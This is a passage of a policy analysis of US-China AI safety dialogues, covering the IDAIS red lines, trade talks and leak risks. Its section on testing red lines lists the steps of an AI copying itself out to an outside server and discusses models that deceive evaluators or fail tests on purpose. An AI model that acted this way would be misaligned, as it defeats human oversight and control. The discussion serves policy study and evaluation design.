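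In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists supplied the missing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries:

- **Replication or improvement:** A system must not be able to copy or improve itself, or build another of similar or greater ability, without a human's explicit approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** A system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
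- **Weapons:** A system must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** A system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

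This was far more specific than Ditchley, but the signatories did not define the words that would decide a real case, such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". They proposed a severe penalty, denying a country access to global markets unless an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard, but did not say who would do the auditing.

The Venice meeting that September dealt with procedure. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing until its model crossed a threshold. It would then have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before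 training continued. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement vague about the risks themselves. The criticism is fair, although the statement did refer readers to the Beijing list. Its larger omission is that it did not specify any of the thresholds it proposed.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for safety evaluations before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and "verifiable" red lines, with an international body to coordinate the checking. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observed that much of this repeated earlier statements. The claim about existing systems was newer, and other researchers could test it.

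The fifth and latest statement came from an April 2026 meeting at the Royal Society in London, held by the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. The scientists focused on people misusing AI and treated loss of control as a later danger. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. The scientists forecast that, on current trends, groups or individuals with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by spring 2027.

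The London demands are also the most practical. Governments could make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA without first agreeing on anything about AI. Developers could give trusted defenders early access to a model so they could fix the weaknesses it finds. The most ambitious demand is for governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The levels are again unspecified, and it is unclear whether states would sign the compact with each other or with the companies.

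### Turning a red line into a test

To enforce the ban on self-copying, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a copy. An AI model is a file, and an agent with access to that file can duplicate it with one command. Companies also let one agent start others to share a job, which creates more running instances of the same model without moving the file. The scientists in Beijing were presumably worried about a system that gets its file onto a computer its operators don't control and keeps running there, rather than about either of these cases.

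An evaluator could test whether a model can copy itself in a sealed network that resembles the internet. The model would be given ordinary software tools and told to survive an upcoming shutdown. It would have to find its own file, gain access to it, obtain a server, transfer the file, start the copy, and keep the copy running after the original was shut down. The evaluator would count how many of these six steps the model completed without human help. Regularly completing four might count as an early warning. Completing all six even once would cross the red line, because the Beijing wording covers what a system can do as well as what it usually does.

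Failing the task would prove much less, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a better prompt, or might have failed on purpose. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The ban on deception is meant to protect the other tests from this, but it is probably the hardest of the five to test, because a model that deceives its evaluators well looks just like an honest one.

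Whether a model would copy itself without being told to is a separate question, and the rate of attempts an evaluator can rule out depends on the number of trials. If a model never tries to copy itself in 100 ordinary jobs, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A company that runs a million jobs a day would see 100 attempts daily at a rate of one in 10,000, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without an attempt to rule that rate out. Even then, the result would hold only if the trials resembled real use and the model could not distinguish the two.

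The signatories want developers to bear most of the burden of showing that their systems will not cross a line. In Venice they also called for outside auditors with access to a company's staff, systems and records. In London they asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test AI systems for cyber and biological capabilities. An American institute could then test American models and a Chinese institute Chinese ones, but each government would have to trust the other's results.

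Dong Ting, who worked on the Tsinghua glossary, thinks scientists can solve part of this problem. Dong suggests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that they decide what to test, what evidence to require before deployment, and how to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights or trade secrets. Dong concedes that verification can't remove politics entirely, and lists where to draw red lines and where test data comes from among the problems.

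The ban on self-improvement has held up less well than the ban on self-copying. In the New York Times essay *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) describes the leading American companies as "hyper-focused" on using AI to develop better AI, and reports that Chinese companies are working on it too. The Beijing text requires human assistance as well as approval, so having a manager approve every training run would not be enough to respect the red line. If AI agents did nearly all the work, it would be difficult to identify the human assistance.

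### Citation and influence

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders of the dialogues, has made the strongest claim about the statements' influence. In FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used them as a reference when making policies and regulations, but does not name a specific policy.

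Citations of the statements are easier to find than policies based on them. The World Economic Forum (2025) mentions the Beijing statement in an article on red lines, but only as an earlier treatment of a "similar concept". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", which is close to the wording of the Shanghai statement. The phrase has evidently spread among people who work on AI governance. But a government could cite the statements without changing its policies, or adopt an idea from one of them without citing it.

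The official declaration that the scientists could most plausibly have influenced is the one that the United States, China and other countries signed at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Ditchley scientists wanted to inform such processes, but they published their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, presumably too late to change a text that diplomats had been negotiating. They had met earlier that month and might have spoken to the negotiators, but there is no public record that they affected the wording.

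China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. It proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had asked for mutual recognition of safety frameworks ten months earlier, but the idea is standard in trade policy, and the drafters could have arrived at it without the scientists. Concordia AI notes that China issued the plan through its annual AI conference, not directly through the central government, and named no body to carry it out.

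The overlap with China's AI Safety Governance Framework is greater. The passage on loss of control that the Chinese glossary quotes from version 2.0 covers much of the Beijing text on replication and power seeking. But researchers had worried about self-copying and power-seeking machines long before IDAIS, so Chinese officials could have found these ideas in dozens of places. The authorities updated the framework's risk classification in version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

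In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest match to the Beijing list, a framework for managing severe AI risks. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and uncontrolled AI research by AI. A companion report tested 18 models against them, in an attempt to do what the scientists had asked. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai one.

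Even here, the laboratory may have influenced the scientists rather than the reverse. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed "yellow lines" as warnings before red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice scientists proposed early-warning thresholds. The Venice signatories also wrote that they were building on companies' responsible scaling policies, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, before IDAIS first met. The scientists probably helped to spread and combine these ideas, but they did not invent most of them.

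Chinese companies have also signed safety commitments, which are run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank. Seventeen companies signed the first version in December 2024, and 22 have signed the update released in July 2025. The commitments have a direct personal connection to the Shanghai statement, which two CAICT experts signed the same week the update was released. Yet the commitments do not include the red lines. According to Concordia AI, the update asks companies to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining those fields, and it drops the original's references to AI agents.

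The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, is a more promising case. In September 2024 the Venice signatories urged states to fund such institutes, and CnAISDA launched in Paris the following February. An official of China's main economic planning agency later confirmed that CnAISDA's member institutions had set it up with government support. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits Chinese policy entrepreneurs and ideas from abroad. IDAIS gave some of these entrepreneurs regular contact with foreign colleagues, so it may well have helped.

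But China had another reason to want an institute, since other governments already had them and those institutes needed a Chinese organisation to talk to. Tsinghua AIIG, one of the university's AI governance institutes, describes CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with its foreign counterparts. Chinese thinking was also changing anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found in August 2024 that Chinese discussion of AI safety had shifted significantly over the previous two years, a period that began more than a year before the Ditchley meeting. Good evidence for crediting IDAIS with the institute would be a proposal to the Chinese government that drew on an IDAIS statement, or an official who remembered being persuaded by one.

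### Who signs, and for whom

The signatories are a poor sample of scientific opinion in either country, because scientists who think AI will stay under control have little reason to attend a meeting about losing control of it. Companies are unevenly represented too. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai, but nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek.

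I think the better defence of the statements is that officials don't need them to be a survey.

If Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in Toronto, and Yao in Beijing sign the same warning, it will be harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the worry as an American trick to slow China down, and for American officials to assume that no Chinese expert shares it.

The signatories also have no mandate, and can't commit even their own employers. They do have access to senior officials, at least in China. After the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to officials there, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, and Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology. But officials can express enthusiasm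 without committing to anything, and the official accounts of the 2025 meetings do not reveal which risks the participants discussed. None of the five dialogues took place in the United States, and IDAIS describes no similar meetings with American officials, although American companies build many of the systems that the red lines would restrict.

The wording is loose partly because everyone has to agree to sign it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) listed more detailed red lines from an expert workshop in Athens, but had to add that they did not represent full consensus among the participants. The IDAIS scientists can answer that they asked for precise tests from the start, and that a vague agreement gives the people who write those tests a starting point.

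The English and Chinese texts don't always match. In the English Ditchley statement, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but in the Chinese version it will. The stakes in the London statement are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These are probably translation errors, but a parallel glossary would at least have shown readers where the two sides differed.

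The word "safety" causes a deeper problem, because the Chinese 安全 also means "security". The Ditchley signatories asked for audits of "information security and model safety", and the Chinese version uses 安全 for both. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry most about political and social dangers, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that contradict the government's position on Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the party. An official with these worries could sincerely agree with the Venice statement that AI safety is a global public good, but have censorship in mind.

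The red lines are less prone to this confusion because they describe acts, such as a model copying itself onto someone else's server, that are the same in either language. Cyberattacks are an even better subject because they threaten both safety and security, and Chan names cybersecurity as one of two large-scale AI risks that have received special attention in China. The London statement may therefore be easier for Beijing to accept than the earlier statements.

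Even with a shared definition, the two countries would still disagree about timing. According to Chan, American technology leaders think AI may soon improve itself faster than people can control, while Chinese companies believe this is a long way off and policymakers seem to agree. The Beijing signatories wanted tests ready before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing a red line. A Chinese official who thinks self-improvement is far off could accept the red line on it but see no hurry to build the test.

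## Talks on trade, chips and company practice

The scientists in the International Dialogues want governments to test AI models, but Washington and Beijing have argued more about the chips that run them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations has held a Track II dialogue on the digital economy since 2019. It publishes the participants' recommendations, so outsiders can compare eight rounds of advice with what the governments did afterwards.

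### The eighth round in Beijing

Ten Americans and ten Chinese discussed data, supply chains and internet-connected devices at the first round of talks in Washington. AI became a main subject in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, leads the American team. Xu Lin, who chairs the China-U.S. Green Fund and used to work for China's main economic planning agency, leads the Chinese team. The organisers send each text to agencies in both governments.

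The eighth round took place from 28 to 31 October 2025. The National Committee lists eight Americans, including consultants, an insurance executive and a lobbyist for technology companies. The Chinese list has at least 16 names, including professors, people from the chip industry and Xiao Qian, who also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Nobody came from a leading AI laboratory. The first round was closer to the technology industry, with staff from Alibaba, Intel, BlackBerry and Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that the US government put on a trade blacklist seven months later.

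In Beijing the participants made six recommendations on AI. They wanted the two countries to:

- agree on norms for advanced AI, such as not launching cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- support the global AI summits and a minimal governance framework, and promote red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, inviting countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks;
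- open bilateral talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on compatible testing methods;
- consider joint research in less sensitive fields such as healthcare, biotechnology and green technology;
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from "bilateral pressures";
- discuss training data, including copyright, synthetic data and joint work on better data sets.

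Compatible testing requires less agreement than a common standard. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same test of whether a model can copy itself, and report the results in the same way, even if their governments disagreed about which result should stop a release.

The main recommendation on semiconductors was to replace broad restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with permits for uses that don't affect national security. A joint technical body would clarify the licensing criteria and create a way for companies to get off the control lists. The participants also wanted both countries to let markets guide investment in chipmaking and to respect intellectual property. They wanted Chinese battery and robotics companies to be able to join projects in the United States, and academic exchanges to resume, with easier visas for Chinese researchers.

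The permits would depend on telling civilian uses from military ones. A hospital could buy chips to train a model that reads scans, then rent them out at night to a weapons designer. An inspector would find every chip in place, and would need records of what the chips had computed to detect the second use. Neither the hospital nor the Chinese government would be keen to share those records.

### Where the two sides disagreed

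Each text is titled "Consensus Agreement" in English. The Chinese title of the 2025 text means "consensus memorandum", which is more accurate because nobody present could agree to anything on a government's behalf.

The participants recorded few open disagreements that year. They noted that they used "safety" differently, and that Americans associate "AI security" with weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. The Chinese described their country's limits on rare earth exports as a response to American chip controls, but acknowledged that the limits could reduce China's market share. The Americans recognised that the limits were hurting the American chip and defence industries.

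Earlier texts were blunter. In 2023 the American team alone called on China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving the country. The teams also disagreed about why so little information on Chinese chip policy was public. The Chinese team attributed this partly to mistrust and American sanctions. In the 2024 text, each side wrote its own account of the other country's restrictions, much as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote separate definitions.

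The most useful disagreement may have been about what AI talks should cover. According to the 2023 text, the Chinese side believed that the most fruitful cooperation on AI would also require agreements on data flows and on export controls for the chips used to train large models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. Any American official who had read the 2023 text would have had some warning of this difference.

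### What governments did with the advice

The organisers date each text by its meeting, which can make the recommendations look more influential than they were. File names suggest the organisers finished the 2023 text on 22 April 2024 and the 2024 text on 11 March 2025, four to five months after each meeting, though officials may have heard the advice sooner.

In the 2023 text, the participants wanted official AI talks to begin before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the talks took place on 14 May, a week before the summit. Biden and Xi had already affirmed the need for such talks in November 2023, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), so the participants added only a deadline.

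The 2024 text suggested that China consider establishing an AI safety institute. Such a body, CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, a month before the apparent date of the final text. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA's origins to concerns among Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, so the dialogue may have added some encouragement but was hardly the source.

The participants also asked Washington in 2024 to consider relaxing controls on advanced chips for civilian use, with checks on how buyers used them. Washington loosened its controls in late 2025, but the commerce secretary said China had not yet bought any of the chips, according to Lohn's (2026) testimony to a commission that advises Congress. The 2025 text forecast that Washington would allow some exports of less advanced chips. It also mentions a "chip tax" on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which President Trump announced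 that December, so the forecast may have been written after the announcement.

The call for bilateral AI talks had a better outcome. The United States said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). By then many others wanted such talks, including the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports, so it would be hard to show that this unofficial dialogue led to the agreement.

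The 2024 text has a more distinctive proposal, which would be easier to trace. The participants suggested a "zero option", under which neither country would implant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure. They argued that total bans are easier to verify than limits, as with the American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An inspector who finds a single missile of a banned type has proof of a violation, but one enforcing a limit has to count them all.

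The analogy works less well for malware. An electricity company that finds hostile code still has to prove who put it there, and code meant for spying can look like code meant for sabotage. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that no code is there. The 2025 proposal to ban cyberattacks on AI data centres avoids some of these problems because victims are more likely to notice an attack than a dormant implant, though only after the damage has started. Neither government has announced an agreement on either proposal. Participants have also asked for a clearer, narrower definition of "national security" since the first round, and were still asking in 2025.

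### Company staff in Geneva

OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts long before the participants in Beijing proposed a dialogue among laboratories. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation specialising in the Middle East and North Africa, had convened two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays the Financial Times report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions.

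No Chinese developer of comparable importance seems to have attended. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part.

The participants discussed the risks of AI, investment in safety research, technical cooperation and policy proposals. One participant told the Financial Times that nobody could set international safety standards without agreement among "this set of actors". But the set was incomplete, because if everyone in Geneva had agreed on a better test, OpenAI could have adopted it, while the Chinese scholars would still have had to persuade a Chinese company to do so.

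Accounts differ on how much the meetings influenced policy discussions, although they all draw on the same newspaper report. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, writes that the talks affected discussions around the UN Security Council's July meeting on AI and Britain's November summit. DailyAI says only that the talks may have contributed to those discussions. Neither names a proposal from Geneva that reached an official text. The first Geneva meeting was in the same month as the Security Council's, which left little time to influence it. But the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, so ideas from the talks had a way to reach governments.

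One participant said future meetings would concentrate on technical ways to align AI with each society's laws and norms. Rivals can discuss these methods more easily than they can discuss which norms are right. But the same training method can teach a model to refuse requests for help building a bomb or to refuse questions about Taiwan, so an American company that shares its methods could end up helping to improve Chinese censorship.

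### What developers can offer

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, calls frontier developers the foremost experts on their own products. They know things that rarely appear in published policies. For example, an American tester might explain that a model failed a self-copying test until the evaluators gave it better tools. A Chinese tester who heard this could change their own test the following week.

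American and Chinese companies have also made similar promises about AI, such as testing a model before release, and their staff could ask each other how they carry out these promises. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw an approaching summit as an opportunity for the companies to agree on safety and security measures.

Company staff who attend these talks may have little power over what their employers do. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose participants who are keen to improve AI safety. A safety researcher fits that description but usually can't delay a product. The researcher depends on an executive to do that, much as a retired official depends on a serving one. The law may also restrict what company staff can share or agree to. In 2024 the Chinese side complained about American limits on exports of model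 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. Some details of dangerous tests are too sensitive to share with anyone.

Commercial conflict has made it harder for participants to speak candidly. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying parts of ChatGPT, and OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026, according to FDD (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. An American engineer who explained how a company detects suspicious users would therefore help Chinese competitors avoid detection.

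*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups consider including Chinese companies or talking to them separately, particularly about ways to identify AI-generated content. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, is an obvious candidate. Separate talks look more realistic than membership, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Identifying AI-generated content is a sensible place to start because companies can discuss it without revealing how they build their best models.

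American developers no longer need Track II talks to reach the leaders of the US and its allies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to the G7 summit in June 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China isn't in the G7, so unofficial talks remain useful for meeting Chinese developers, if organisers can persuade them to attend.

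### High-level access in August 2026

On 24 August 2026, the day before the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing, the American delegates met Wang Huning, a member of the seven-man Standing Committee that runs the Communist Party, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). John Thornton, the Asia Society's co-chair, and Kevin Rudd, its president and a former Australian prime minister, also met a deputy foreign minister.

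Almost all the officials seem to have been on the Chinese side. The Americans named in China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) were Thornton, the current and former presidents of the US-China Business Council, and Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon. None held government office or worked for an AI developer. They could take a message to China's top officials, but they were poorly placed to discuss how to test an AI model.

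AI was also a small part of the agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists it between healthcare and food security among the subjects on which representatives wanted to cooperate. The Americans raised AI risks with Wang, and Cox told China Daily that both countries could agree to stop AI from harming children. But in Global Times's account, Liu Haixing, the Chinese host, named trade, agriculture and tourism among the areas for cooperation, and did not name AI.

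A month later the two presidents agreed to official AI talks. The governments were already planning those talks before the Track 1.5 meeting, since the Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) noted reports on 19 August that the two sides had not settled the venue, participants or scope. No published account of the meeting mentions the delegates helping with such details, though they may have done so.

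### Buying time

Participants in the 2025 Digital Economy round called Track II "even more indispensable" and said it was often the only working venue for substantive exchange. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a separate dialogue on economics that includes AI, is more modest, saying that these dialogues buy time. Shortly before the September summit, he told NPR that such talks can't fill a vacuum of leadership or solve the biggest problems alone.

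The Digital Economy dialogue supports his view. Its participants spent years recommending fewer trade restrictions, but it was Trump and Xi who postponed several of them, when they met in South Korea during the Beijing round. Gaining time is also less useful in AI than in trade. A tariff is much the same a year later, but developers had replaced the leading models of October 2025 by the time the presidents agreed to official AI talks, eleven months after the Beijing round.

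## Which subjects can usefully be discussed: a document study, an expert poll and the problem of leaks

A round of unofficial talks lasts a few days, so its organisers have time for only a few subjects. Researchers have tried to help them choose by comparing what the two countries have already written about AI, asking experienced negotiators what could work, and working out which conversations might give away secrets. These methods don't always favour the same subjects. Experts in one poll ranked AI's role in biological and other weapons of mass destruction highly, but it is also among the hardest subjects to discuss in detail without helping someone build such weapons.

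### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a January 2025 paper by Saad Siddiqui and seven colleagues, looks for common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules for developing AI. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They judged how far the two countries' documents overlapped in the risks they mention and the measures they propose.

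The document study found strong or moderate overlap on several points. Documents from both countries mention opaque algorithms and unreliable systems as risks. They also call for governments to involve companies, researchers and other interested groups in decisions about AI, and describe ways AI could improve safety.

Siddiqui and colleagues matched subjects to different kinds of talks. They would leave the subjects closest to national security to governments, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments and companies would discuss technical standards for reliability, robustness (whether a system keeps working in unusual conditions) and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Industry groups would discuss the labelling of AI-generated content. Track II talks would cover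 "emerging or novel approaches to safety and governance", especially where the two countries' views may already be close.

The suggestion for Track II is the vaguest of these, partly because of the method. Comparing documents can only identify subjects that somebody has already written about, whereas unofficial talks are probably most useful on subjects where neither government has a position yet.

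The researchers also set aside subjects that were too sensitive or tied to existing disputes. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander similarly proposed that the two governments discuss cyber threats, misuse of AI for weapons and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Excluding such subjects makes for calmer meetings, but it suits Washington better than Beijing, since the Chinese team in the Digital Economy dialogue wanted to discuss chips too.

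### Shared words and different intentions

Giving two documents the same label shows that both mention a subject, but not why they mention it or what either government would do about it. An American document might call for transparency so that a bank has to explain to an applicant why its algorithm refused a loan. Chinese rules require influential online services to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, which also oversees censorship. Both count as transparency, but an American negotiator who proposed "more transparency" might not want what China offered.

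An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), contains an even clearer example. It collects public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders in both countries, and quotes a Chinese standard for generative AI under which companies should be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. These abilities closely resemble some of the red lines drawn by scientists in the International Dialogues at about the same time. But under the same standard, companies should also suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day, and the main security risks it lists include incitement to overthrow the socialist system. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both endorse the standard's aim of "security" while agreeing only about the self-copying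 models.

People looking for agreement can also see more of it than exists. The summary of Siddiqui's study, like some press reports, overstates what Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 by calling it an agreement to limit AI in nuclear weapons control systems.

Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worried about systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Their method can show that such concern exists but not how common it is. They searched for terms such as the Chinese for "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk", and kept statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. They said that the search was not systematic and that they were not trying to describe the debate about how likely those dangers were.

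Some of the document study's evidence also came from Track II. Two of the joint statements it draws on are from the International Dialogues, and Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the Chinese experts it quotes, helped to found the series. It would be somewhat circular to cite these statements as evidence that a new dialogue would find common ground.

One of the main differences they noted has narrowed now that China has a counterpart to the American AI safety institute. Official American attitudes changed twice. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior official for China on the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration at first openly mocked AI safety. It began to take the subject seriously in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. The senators and scientists whom Wasil and Durgin quoted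 had not changed their minds, but for more than a year their statements were a poor guide to what the American government would discuss.

Siddiqui's study had a similar problem. It came out on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so some of the American documents probably went out of date almost at once.

### What former negotiators thought would work

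Documents can't show whether talks on a subject would make progress. In September 2026 Kimmel published a poll of seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. They rated 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that governments could make meaningful progress, and on value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

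Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two subjects above 50% for feasibility, presumably meaning above the midpoint of the scale. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, which both countries use. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

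When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects led:

- AI that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Of the four subjects, only nuclear risk was also one of the two that the former officials considered feasible. The other three must be on the list because of their value or because the Track II group was optimistic.

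The groups are so small that if one former official had given a subject 4 instead of 2, that group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point, the two groups would have to differ by about 1.2 points on a single subject for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The Track II group's higher averages on nearly all the subjects are stronger evidence of a real difference, but the same six people rated every subject, so one or two who tend to be optimistic could have raised all the averages.

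If the gap is real, the former officials may know more about how talks fail. China broke off contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Former officials have also seen governments that want to talk but not to act, perhaps because they need something to announce at a summit or hope to delay binding rules. But the two governments had held only one round of official talks on AI safety by then, so most of this experience came from other subjects. The Track II group may have a better idea of which tests and safeguards Chinese experts would accept.

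Selection could produce the same gap. People who think talking to China is a waste of time are unlikely to spend a week at an unofficial dialogue, so the Track II group would contain few pessimists even if its members knew as much as the former officials. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, which could have narrowed both groups further. All the former officials were American, although feasibility depends just as much on Beijing.

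Hope may play a part too, since people who consider a danger urgent have a reason to believe that something can be done about it, and dialogue organisers have to persuade donors that it can. The groups may also have understood "meaningful progress" differently. A diplomat might mean a text that China will abide by, while a scientist might be satisfied if both delegations left with the same understanding of a test.

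Selection seems the safest explanation, because it requires neither group to be ignorant or naive. But a poll of 13 people is too small to distinguish it from the other explanations. In a better poll, both groups would predict specific events, such as whether the two governments will publish a shared definition within a year, and researchers would then check who was right.

The poll is also easy to misapply to Track II, because Kimmel asked what governments could achieve. A low feasibility score is not necessarily a reason to leave a subject off an unofficial agenda. Outsiders might do well to start with important subjects on which officials are stuck.

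The poll and the document study are not independent either, because Kimmel took some of the 12 subjects from Siddiqui and colleagues. Kimmel found that experts valued these subjects, but the experts might not have suggested them unprompted.

### How talks could leak

Guest and Williams wrote the most detailed analysis of what participants might give away, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They distinguish two dangers. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive capabilities or greater dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems already are.

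Proliferation can happen even when participants discuss only safety. Developers learned to train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make the models safer, but the technique also made them more useful. An American who explained a better version of it would help a Chinese company build better products and perhaps better weapons.

A participant might reveal a capability deliberately to build trust, but the choice of subject can also reveal one. If American company staff keep returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that an unreleased American model has become good at carrying them out. They may draw the same conclusion if they hear that a company has started testing for that danger. A rival who learns of a weakness can exploit it, and one who learns that a feared capability doesn't exist may act more boldly.

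It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, and a later model in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments that overestimate a rival might even slow down if they learned the truth.

The safer and riskier versions of a subject are often close together:

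| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from using outside auditors | Details of how a company audits its own models |
| Regulation | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, judging from unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect a model's weights |
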